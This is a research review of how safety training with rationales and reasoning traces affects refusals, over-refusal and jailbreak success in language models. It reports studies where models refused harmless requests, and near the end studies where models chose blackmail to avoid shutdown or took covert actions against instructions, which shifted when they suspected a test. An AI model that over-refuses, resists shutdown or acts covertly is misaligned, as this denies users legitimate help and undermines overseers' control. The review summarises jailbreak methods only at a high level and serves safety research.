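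They then blanked out one word of the prompt at a time to see which words affected this entropy. In 79 hand-sorted XSTest examples, the most influential words for the rationale-only model were meaningful in 99% of cases. For the model with refusal sentences, the influential words were alarming in 61% of cases and uninformative in 30%. This fits the keyword experiment, but it covers one model and depends on the researchers' own classification.

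A similar mechanism may explain why specific rationales help. If a model begins by naming the act, as in "Shooting a good photo", it would be unlikely to go on to claim that the act is illegal. But a generic opening like "Engaging in this kind of behavior" can lead into a refusal whatever the prompt was about. This is a guess, because Kim and Kim did not run their internal analyses on the generic and specific versions.

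### How well the result holds up

Length does not explain the advantage of rationales over refusal sentences. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which reduced the average length from 361 characters to 98, close to the 89 of the refusal sentence alone. Llama trained on these shortened rationales still answered 74% of XSTest, compared with 48% after training on refusal sentences.

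More data made the stock refusal sentences more harmful. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, Llama trained only on refusal sentences went from answering 48% of XSTest to 16%, while the rationale-only version stayed at 70%. The rationale-only versions of the other three models lost 7 to 11 points, but each remained well ahead of its refusal-only counterpart. The effect of the refusal sentence also persisted in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. However, the comparison between generic and specific rationales covers only the four smaller models and 256 safety examples.

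The reasons seem to have helped against jailbreaks, and the refusal sentence added little. The table gives average compliance with harmful prompts over four tests: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench.

| Model | Refusal sentence only (%) | Rationale only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 15 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 13 | 14 |
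| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 15 | 16 |

The refusal-only versions of Llama and Mistral had complied with at most 5% of the plainly harmful requests, so those easy tests hid a weakness. The rationales that helped were in their original wording, and generic ones might have worked as well.

Kim and Kim's judging rules probably exaggerate the harm done by the refusal sentence. They count a response to a harmless prompt as a refusal if it contains any apology, disclaimer or ethical warning, even if it then answers the question. In one example, a model asked how to shoot a goal in football apologises for having no body and then gives advice. A model trained to open with an apology may do so even when it goes on to answer. This problem affects the comparison between generic and specific rationales less, because neither version contains a refusal sentence.

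All these rationales also appear in the visible answer, with no reasoning trace before it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not remove the gap between the versions, but such a prompt is a weak substitute for training a model on traces.

### Explanations that come before the decision

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of generic and specific explanations using reasoning traces. The closest studies train models to write an explanation before deciding, so the explanation at least appears where a trace would.

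*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 base models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests were either bare refusals or a rationale followed by a standard refusal. With rationales written by GPT-4, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered rose by 2 to 32 percentage points. Llama-2-70B improved the most, from 64% to 96%. Compliance with harmful prompts rose or fell by no more than five points.

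The model being trained wrote some of the rationales, and these helped less on XSTest than GPT-4's in all 15 cases. This difference is weak evidence about specificity, though. The examples that guided the self-written rationales only restate what each query asks for. The example given to GPT-4 concerns killing a neighbour's dog, and its rationale mentions only that problems with pets need safe and legal handling. Si and colleagues did not test generic rationales as a control, so the benefit could come from naming the request, from GPT-4's better writing, or from delaying the refusal.

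Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the intent behind a request between special tags before responding. The training data contained 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones. The statements describe what the user wants without labelling it harmful or harmless, because a mistaken label could lead to an unnecessary refusal. The PAIR attack then succeeded 19% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98% after ordinary safety fine-tuning, and 40% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 96%. But the ordinary fine-tuning included no disguised requests, so the improvement could come from training on those requests as well as from stating the intent.

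Naming the request may still not be enough, since the model also has to judge it. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) trains models on traces that first describe the problem, then assess its harmfulness, and then reason towards an answer. Removing the assessment made the models much less safe, while removing the description mainly damaged their reasoning ability. This suggests that the assessment matters more for safety than the description does, but it doesn't show how specific the assessment has to be.

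An assessment can also become a formality. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined traces from four models on 1,000 harmful prompts. Most traces stayed safe throughout, which the paper compares to rubber-stamping, and those that turned harmful rarely became safe again. The paper links both patterns to over-refusal, but this test included no harmless prompts.

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, put the same disguises, such as role-play, on harmful and harmless requests. They trained models to restate each request without the disguise and then respond to it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 22% to 64% on reworded harmful prompts, but also from 26% to 70% on difficult harmless ones. Ordinary refusal training gave 36% and 79%, so restating the request was better on both measures for this model.

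Wu and colleagues then kept the restatement and changed the training objective. They had the model restate several disguised versions of each request and measured, right after each restatement, how strongly it leaned towards refusing or answering. The new objective penalises differences in this leaning between versions of the same request, as well as an average that leans towards the wrong verdict. Refusals of harmful prompts fell to 47%, still about twice the original rate, and over-refusal fell to 17%, below its level before training. The restatements had the same content in both methods, so most of the reduction in over-refusal probably came from training the model to connect the restated request with the right verdict.

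## Does it matter which rules the trace reasons from?

The exact rules seem to matter less for blocking harmful requests than for avoiding needless refusals, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have replaced detailed rules with short ones and compared careful reasoning about a rule with superficial reasoning. Nobody appears to have trained a model on safety traces that reason from irrelevant or deliberately wrong rules. Most of the existing comparisons also change something else, such as the answers or how researchers selected examples.

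### What OpenAI's ablations varied

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. OpenAI ran several on deliberative alignment in 2024. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese translation and commentary *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning on traces gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning then refined that reasoning. Both training stages relied on OpenAI's specifications, so comparing them cannot show whether shorter, irrelevant or wrong rules would have worked as well.

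OpenAI argues for putting rules in traces partly by contrasting this approach with Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce training labels, but the trained model never sees the principles, so OpenAI argues that the model loses the knowledge they contain. Training one model both ways, with the same rules, would test this. In its main results, OpenAI instead compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which differ from o1 in far more than their safety training.

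### Superficial reasoning from the same rules

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, kept the rules fixed and changed how thoroughly the traces applied them. They wrote five short policies, four against kinds of harm and one for being helpful and respectful. In their method, AIDSAFE, Mixtral 8x22B separated the harmless and harmful intentions behind a request, then drafted reasoning and an answer. Two copies of the model took turns correcting and extending the draft, and another copy removed repetitive, deceptive or policy-inconsistent thoughts. For the control, the same model wrote each trace in a single pass.

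A grading model scored both sets of traces from 1 to 5. For faithfulness to the policies, the AIDSAFE traces averaged 4.27 and the single-pass traces 3.85, while the scores for relevance, coherence and completeness differed by at most 0.06. Smaller models trained on the single-pass traces were about as safe as those trained on the AIDSAFE traces, but they refused noticeably more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that these models had overfitted to incomplete, surface-level reasoning about the policies.

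This is one of the better controls available because the teacher and the rules stayed the same. But the students trained on different answers as well as different reasoning, since both were revised in the copies. The step that separates harmless from harmful intentions could also explain the result, because XSTest's prompts require that distinction. A model might benefit from that step even without any mention of a policy in the trace.

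The study's main comparison is less informative about rules. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on three tests and the percentage of XSTest prompts each model answered.

| Model | Training | BeaverTails | WildChat | Jailbreaks | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 76.0 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Existing safe answers | 79.6 | 33.5 | 67.0 | 87.6 |
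| Mistral-7B | AIDSAFE traces and answers | 96.0 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 94.1 | 95.5 | 72.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Existing safe answers | 88.0 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIDSAFE traces and answers | 97.0 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 93.6 |

The existing answers came from older datasets, while Mixtral 8x22B wrote the new ones. Training on the existing answers made Qwen much less safe than before, so they were a weak baseline. Some of AIDSAFE's advantage over them probably comes from its better answers.

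### Selecting traces that apply the right rules

To build STAR-1, Wang and colleagues kept only traces that a judge gave full marks, and one of the criteria was whether the trace applied the relevant rules. They compiled a policy for each of eight categories of harm from the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted harmful requests from 18 sources into these categories, and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a trace and answer for each request with the matching policy in its prompt.

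The STAR-1 paper compared its dataset with SafeChain, whose traces do not explicitly cite policies, and with 1,000 examples from its own collection that the judge had rated lower. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses across four tests for two models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training data | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1 | 67.1 |
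| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| Lower-rated examples, 1,000 | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 90.3 | 93.3 |
| STAR-1 without its traces | 54.1 | 79.2 |

Wang and colleagues credit policy-based reasoning for STAR-1's 25-point average lead over the same number of SafeChain examples. But SafeChain also contains different requests and did not go through the same filter. Changing the teacher can also have a large effect. When *ThinkSafe* trained a distilled DeepSeek model on safety data from a Qwen3 model of similar size, the DeepSeek model's average score on safety tests fell by 14.3 points (lower is better).

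The comparison with lower-rated examples is better controlled, because the teacher, the policies and the number of examples were the same. STAR-1 led by 12 points on average. However, the judge's rating combines safety, relevance of the rules and soundness of the reasoning, so an example could be rated low because its answer was unsafe. A better experiment would use the individual scores to select examples with full marks for safety and reasoning but low marks for relevance, then train a model on them. If that model did as well as one trained on STAR-1, citing the right rule would seem to matter little.

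Part of STAR-1's lead may also come from a greater tendency to refuse, because all its training requests are harmful. Two models trained on it answered an average of 68.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding harmless examples to the training data raised this to 78.1% and lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. The comparisons with SafeChain and with the lower-rated examples measure safety and general reasoning ability, but not over-refusal.

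Even well-filtered, policy-based traces did not help every model. Ordinary chat models, which had not learned to write traces, were safer when Wang and colleagues trained them without the traces. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses 97.7% of the time when trained without traces and 91.4% when trained with them. For these models, the unfamiliar format may have outweighed any benefit from the rules.

### Detailed rules or worked cases

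Jin and colleagues tested whether models need detailed rules. Their full rule set covers twelve categories of harm, with objectives, rules, default behaviour and style guidance. The alternative was a brief principle, such as reflecting well on social norms and the law, and worked cases showing how to handle particular requests. They compare the rules to statutes and the cases to precedents. For example, a rule against helping with cyberattacks might lead a model to refuse to help an instructor whose students will attack a practice website, while a case can show why the setting matters.

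They fine-tuned a reasoning model, Deepthought-8B, and a non-reasoning model, Llama-3-8B, on the same 500 harmful requests with different outputs. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for PAIR and PAP, the two rewording attacks described earlier.

| Training output | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
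| Refusal sentence only | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Traces from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Traces from brief rules and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Brief rules with cases did better than detailed rules in all four columns and on XSTest, although the difference for Deepthought under PAIR was only about four requests out of 313. Using only the refusal sentence gave the lowest attack success in three columns, but it made the models refuse harmless requests indiscriminately.

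This experiment changes the rules more directly than AIDSAFE or STAR-1 does, but it both shortens the rules and adds cases. Separating the two effects would require traces from brief rules without cases and from detailed rules with cases. Better filtering probably does not explain the result, because GPT-4o had removed poor examples from the detailed-rule set, while the case-based set still contained refusals with no reasoning and some traces that complied with harmful requests.

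Jin and colleagues also put the rules in the prompt without training the models on them. Against Llama-3-8B, the detailed rules raised the PAIR attack's success rate from 44% to 78%, and the brief rules with cases raised it to 72%. Against Deepthought, the detailed rules lowered it from 84% to 56%, and the brief rules with cases lowered it to 48%. So supplying rules can make a model easier to attack, perhaps when it has not learned to reason with them. The detailed rules also made every model tested less helpful on harmless prompts. Jin and colleagues suspect that long lists of harms draw a model's attention to words like "eliminate", even in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

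### General rules, hints and a plain instruction to refuse

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *STAR-S* that prompts containing only safety rules made models too cautious, so they added general rules to make the models consider helpfulness as well. This suggests that the choice of rules affects over-refusal, and AIDSAFE's helpfulness policy may work the same way. But they observed this while designing prompts, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained with and without the general rules would be.

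In STAR-S, a model generates its own training traces with the rules in its prompt. The researchers often start the trace with a flawed passage that could lead to a harmful answer, so that the model has to correct it. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, they add a hint that the request is harmful and the opening may be flawed. They then remove unsuitable responses, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and use the fine-tuned model to generate traces for a second round. They exclude the flawed passage from the training loss, so the model learns to recover from it without learning to write it.

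The table gives the average percentage of safe responses over six kinds of jailbreak. The third and fourth rows both show results from ordinary fine-tuning, but on traces generated with different instructions.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Untrained model with rules in its prompt | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Training on traces generated from the rules | 81.1 | 87.4 |
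| Training on traces generated with an instruction to refuse if harm is detected | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| STAR-S | 93.6 | 95.8 |

(The paper gives 94.2 for the last figure, but the six scores average 95.8.)

STAR-S outperforms ordinary fine-tuning, but the gain does not come from different rules. Its hints help the model produce acceptable responses to difficult requests that the filter would otherwise discard, so they also change which examples the model trains on. The largest gain, about 29 points on both models, was on CodeChameleon, an attack that encrypts a request and hides it in code.

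Comparing the third and fourth rows is more informative about rules. An instruction to refuse explicitly on detecting harm, borrowed from RealSafe-R1, worked about as well on average as the researchers' own rules, but the results differed widely on individual tests. On CodeChameleon, the rule-based traces gave 61% and 66% safe responses on the two models, compared with 35% and 42% for the plain instruction. On Salad-Attack, a mixture of older jailbreaks, the plain instruction led by 16 and 13 points. Rules may help more when a model has to work out what a request means, but the two instructions differ in too many ways to be sure that the rules caused these results.

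### Good actions compared with the reasons for them

A comparison by Anthropic gives stronger evidence that including reasons helps more than good examples alone, although it concerns visible explanations, not traces. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant never took the unethical option reduced the rate only to 15%.

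They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as being honest or leaving important decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 examples, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

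The researchers tried several principles separately, including honesty, transparency, deference to people and respect for established norms. An instruction combining several of them worked best. These tests come close to varying the rules behind the reasons, but every principle was relevant to the situations. The instructions may also have improved the assistant's actions, since a response can avoid blackmail and still handle the situation poorly.

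Another of their datasets could be adapted to test the effect of an irrelevant rule. Users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrites each draft answer with the relevant section of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) in view. After training, the rate of unethical actions was about 1% with the rewriting step and 19% without it. Rewriting the drafts with an unrelated section in view would show how much of this gain comes from the relevant principles and how much from rewriting at all.

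Kumarage and colleagues generated deliberately bad reasoning about policies, but they used it to teach a model what to avoid. They inserted misleading beliefs into a model's prompt to produce traces that broke the rules, then used these traces as rejected examples in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. Testing whether wrong rules teach safe behaviour as well as correct ones would require training a model to imitate traces that reason from wrong rules but still end with the right verdict.

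### What happens if a rule changes after training?

Changing a rule after training tests more directly whether a model applies rules or has only learned to talk about them. Suppose a developer trains a model on rule-based traces, then adds an arbitrary rule to its prompt that forbids explaining card tricks. A model that applies rules should refuse to explain a card trick, still explain a coin trick, and go back to explaining card tricks when the prompt permits them. The rule needs to be arbitrary because a model could refuse to help with bomb-making just from what it already knows about bombs.

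For a set of requests that the rule covers, the effect is

D = P(refuse | rule forbids) − P(refuse | rule permits).

A model that refuses 90% of these requests under both rules has a D of zero. A model that refuses 95% when the rule forbids them and 10% when it permits them has a D of 0.85. The requests are identical in both conditions, so alarming words in them cannot produce the difference. A test that only added prohibitions would be much weaker, since a model that refused everything would pass.

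Many models can follow instructions in a prompt without any safety training, so a high D alone would not show that the traces caused it. The experimenter would also need to measure D before training, and after training on irrelevant rules or on verdicts alone. If correct rules produced a higher D than irrelevant ones, the content of the traces would have taught the model something about applying rules. If D were the same, it would more likely reflect an ability the model already had.

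A low D is harder to interpret. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of training as building safety instructions into a model's weights, so that it no longer needs them in the prompt. A model that has learned the old rule well may therefore keep applying it after the prompt changes. The traces could help identify the problem. If they accurately cite the old rule, that would suggest the model had learned the rule's content. If they cite the new rule but the model still gives the old verdict, that would suggest it had learned to mention rules without applying them.

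Nobody appears to have run this check on a model trained with rule-based traces. *BabelSafe* (2026) comes closest, testing a guard model that receives rules in its prompt and classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe. After a second stage of training introduced new rules, the model's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for classifying requests was 0.97 under both the old and new rules. Because the model had already trained on the new rules, this shows only that it had not forgotten the old ones. It doesn't show whether the model could apply a rule it had never seen.

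Another approach is to keep the rules outside the model. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains models to retrieve safety rules while they reason, which should make a rule easier to replace. In an ablation, training on similar traces without the retrieval steps damaged general reasoning ability. The ablation also used a new sample of prompts and removed two penalties from the reinforcement learning, so the missing retrieval may not be the only cause.

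In its 2024 paper, OpenAI says it expects its policies to keep changing, and argues that training models to follow the current ones builds the skills needed to align models with any future policy. The developers gain these skills, and they can generate new traces and train again. Good results under the original rules cannot show whether the model itself has learned to apply a revised rule.

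## Do trained models use their safety reasoning when they decide?

Open reasoning models seem to use their safety reasoning much less than their traces suggest. Researchers can usually predict the verdict from a model's internal state at the first token of the trace, and most passages where the model appears to change its mind have no detectable effect on the outcome. The trace does affect the decision in some harder cases. But even a model that ignored its trace completely could have learned its judgement from the reasons in its training data, so these findings don't settle whether the content of training traces matters.

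### Teaching signal and working steps

The content of a safety rationale could matter during fine-tuning, when the model answers, or both. During fine-tuning, it could teach the model to treat counterfeiting as a crime, whether or not the model later writes that down. When the model answers, writing that the user wants to make counterfeit money could make it more likely to refuse.

Training on rationales can help a model even when it doesn't use them as steps toward its answer, as in Ross and colleagues' experiments, where the explanation came after the verdict. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) compares student models trained with the rationale before the answer and after it. The students did better with the rationale after the answer, even though they then didn't need to write one at test time. Kim and Kim's results on safety data also fit this, since prompting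 their trained models to think step by step made little difference.

Evidence that a model ignores its trace when it decides counts only against the claim that it uses the reasoning in the trace to reach its decision. The model may have learned its quick judgement from good reasons during training, and training on bad reasons might have given it a worse judgement that was just as quick.

### Predicting the verdict from the first token

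*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is the most thorough study of reasoning traces in refusals. It tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts included 2,500 harmful requests written to get past safety training and 2,885 harmless requests, most of which resembled harmful ones.

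The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the first token of its trace and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that state whether the model would eventually refuse. They measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95. When the researchers converted the scores into yes-or-no predictions, accuracy was about 88%, giving refusals and answers equal weight.

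A successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has decided, because a probe could do fairly well just by detecting, from the internal state, the kinds of request that the model tends to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a medical model in which signs of concern appeared while it processed 11 of 14 unsafe requests that it went on to refuse, and none of 20 harmless ones. But the same signs appeared for six unsafe requests that it answered, so they marked requests as sensitive without predicting whether the model would refuse.

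A probe can also pick up what the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a model solving logic puzzles just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. Their probes identified that candidate 97% of the time but the model's final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. In a different model and task, they could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate, so this problem doesn't always occur.

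The first word of the trace can still change the model's decision. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) forced two distilled DeepSeek models to begin their traces with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety". Harmful responses fell from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in the other. The decision was evidently not fixed by the end of the prompt, but one word contains no reasoning about the request. SAFEPATH's longer opening, "Let's think about safety first", also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5% to 22% in the first model and from 13% to 38% in the second, so at least part of its effect was a greater tendency to refuse.

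Outside safety, the timing of decisions varies. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. When they changed the model's internal state to reverse that choice, the model often justified the new choice in its trace. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a model's decision was barely detectable through the first three quarters of its reasoning (AUROC 0.64 to 0.68) and became clear only at the end (0.976).

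### Changes of mind that leave the verdict alone

Resampling gives more direct evidence than a probe. An experimenter cuts a trace at some point, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how many continuations end in a refusal. If nearly all of them end the same way, the rest of the trace is unlikely to change the outcome. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the trace.

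They also looked for passages where the text seemed to waver. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing from one side to the other. For each swing, the researchers sampled continuations from before and after it and compared their verdicts. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the verdict. About three quarters of all swings came after the outcome had settled on one verdict.

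Among the remaining swings, between 87% and 98% of those with a significant effect moved the verdict in the direction the text implied, so passages leaning towards refusal usually made refusal more likely when they had a significant effect. Such effects were rare, though. Qwen3-8B's traces averaged 1.2 swings each, but only 0.1 swings with a significant effect.

This test could miss small effects. With 100 continuations on each side, a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant. Small effects can also add up. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model misleading hints about multiple-choice questions. They found that the hints biased its reasoning a little at a time, and that usually no single sentence accounted for the wrong answer.

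The first fifth of a trace may also contain most of the useful content. In a 500-token trace, that is 100 tokens, which is enough to name the requested act and say why it is harmful. Even when the outcome is settled, the model may still need the trace, since it could write the same good reasons and depend on them every time.

Ri and colleagues partly addressed this last possibility by comparing the models with and without thinking, and found that thinking did not improve their decisions overall. They also cut traces short at different points. Longer thinking tended to make three of the four models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, but it tended to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little. More reasoning mostly seemed to change how willing the models were to answer, and did little to help them distinguish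 harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A retest of six training methods

Even if ordinary reasoning models make little use of their traces, safety training might teach them to use their traces more. Ri and colleagues tested this with six published methods. STAR-1 trains on the small, filtered set of policy-based traces described earlier, and SafeKey adds training objectives centred on the sentence where the trace turns to safety. R1-ACT uses traces in which the model explicitly assesses whether the request is harmful, and ThinkSafe uses traces that the model generates itself. RAPO and STAIR add reinforcement learning or preference training. For three of the four models, the table shows the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, both in percent.

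| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

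No method lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any model. STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's attack success from 86.9% to 41.0%, but over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 instead made the model answer far more requests, both harmful and harmless. After RAPO training, GPT-OSS-20B refused a larger share of the harmless prompts (67.5%) than of the harmful ones (56%).

Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly trade one error for the other. This is true of STAR-1 on Qwen3-8B, where the sum of the two error rates fell only from 92.9 to 86.5. RAPO lowered the same model's sum to 69.7, which looks more like an improvement in judgement but doesn't prove one. Qwen3-8B originally refused almost nothing, so its first extra refusals may have fallen on the most obviously harmful prompts.

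The retest used each method's original training settings for every model, so poor tuning may explain some of the worst results. RAPO did badly on Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and it also needed changes to work with their trace formats.

Yang, Yu and colleagues independently found the same side effect of STAR-1 on Qwen3-8B. Attack success on a set of jailbreaks fell from 39.8% to 5.5%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 44.8%. The tradeoff was much better on a distilled DeepSeek model, where attack success fell from 50.8% to 7.8% and over-refusal rose only from 5.2% to 25.2%. The amount of over-refusal caused by training on the same traces evidently depends on the model.

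The retest also measured whether training made traces more influential, and the results depended on who had written the training traces. When models were trained on their own traces, with ThinkSafe or STAIR, their verdicts were still easy to predict from the first token, and their traces contained fewer swings of either kind. When models were trained on external traces, with STAR-1 and SafeKey, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 and the total number of swings fell, but the number that affected the verdict stayed about the same. External traces may therefore delay the decision slightly, perhaps because the student is less familiar with their reasoning style. Neither approach consistently made models deliberate more.

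Ri and colleagues suggest that training on curated traces, even with a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, may not be enough to produce real deliberation, and that developers may need to reward deliberation directly. But they did not damage any training traces, so their results cannot show whether Qwen3-8B learned anything from STAR-1's careful reasons that it would not have learned from irrelevant ones.

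### When the trace does move the decision

Altering a trace can change the verdict. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B requests for music playlists, some of which broke rules on harm or hate. They inserted a flawed step about halfway through the trace and let the model continue. For example, when the request was for a playlist celebrating fascist history, they inserted an argument that musical taste is subjective and that some people might find controversial songs inspiring.

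The researchers called a case "hard" if the insertion changed the outcome and "easy" if it did not. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states on unsafe and safe prompts, then measured how closely each reasoning step after the insertion aligned with that difference. In hard cases, the insertion caused a shift that lasted for many steps, while in easy cases the model reacted briefly and then returned to its original course.

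This shows that a model can take up a bad reason and act on it, but not how often it relies on its own reasons. The researchers selected the "hard" cases because their outcomes changed, so the requests were not necessarily difficult to judge. One was a harmless request for classic rock. The clearest results also concern harmless requests, because few harmful ones remained after filtering. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the trace helps maintain refusals. They tested one model with 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests.

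A model can also move towards refusing during its trace and then not refuse. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise the internal states that precede a refusal, then applied it throughout the traces of several models. In models with poor safety training, the probe's refusal score rose during the trace, levelled off, and dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes its trace with a fixed marker. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in safer models, whose scores dropped little or not at all.

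In the unsafe models, something at the end of the trace seemed to suppress the refusal. The researchers attributed much of this effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Disabling some of them reduced attack success to below 10%. Cutting the trace short also led to more refusals.

It is less certain that the score measures an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary chat, so it may partly detect harmful subject matter. This could also explain why Yin and colleagues' probe gave high scores to traces that ended in compliance, while Ri and colleagues' probe, which was trained on final verdicts on difficult prompts, predicted the outcome from the start. Under either reading, a trace can contain a correct assessment of the request without determining the answer.

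Yin and colleagues then used the drop to choose training data, selecting the 700 of 40,000 safety examples on which the score fell most. Training on these reduced the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on two models from about 32% to 5% and 3%, while training on the full set reduced it to 2.5% and 1%. They tested general reasoning ability but not over-refusal, so these models may have become too quick to refuse.

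### Larger models and other decisions

Ri and colleagues studied only open models of moderate size, and only decisions to refuse or comply. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) covers 18 models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model's score is its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its rate on harmless ones. In four of five model families, the reasoning model scored no better than its non-reasoning counterpart. In the best-controlled comparison, between two versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the version with thinking scored 0.43 and the version without scored 0.65.

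DeepSeek R1 was the exception, scoring higher than the ordinary DeepSeek model. A smaller Qwen model trained on R1's traces refused 65% of harmful prompts, compared with R1's 85%, while both refused 8% of harmless ones. The paper concludes that the smaller model learned the format of R1's reasoning but not its judgement. However, the two models also differ in size and original training, so this comparison alone cannot establish that.

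For decisions other than refusal, the kind of sentence in the reasoning seems to matter. Macar and colleagues studied four open models, three of them very large, in a fictional scenario where a model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Removing sentences that formed a plan affected whether the model chose blackmail more than removing statements about self-preservation, which had almost no effect. Sentences pasted in from elsewhere had much less influence than sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated in context. Experiments that insert text from elsewhere, like the playlist study, may therefore underestimate how much a model uses its own reasoning.

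*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* also provides evidence, from closed models. It describes using deliberative alignment to try to stop OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from taking covert actions against their instructions. Adding or removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" in the models' traces changed how often they took such actions. The content of the traces therefore affected the models' behavior, but the influential remarks were about being tested, not about why the covert action would be wrong.

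## Does safety training teach judgement or bring out what the model already knows?

For familiar kinds of harm, safety training seems mostly to bring out what the model already knows. According to the elicitation hypothesis, a model can recognise most harmful requests before it trains on any safety traces, and the traces only get it to use that knowledge. If so, a trace could work mainly through its format, because a model that learned to stop and consider safety could supply the missing content itself, as the models trained on SAFEPATH's opening sentence seemed to do. The hypothesis is less able to explain how models handle rules they have never learned and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

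### Recognising harm and helping anyway

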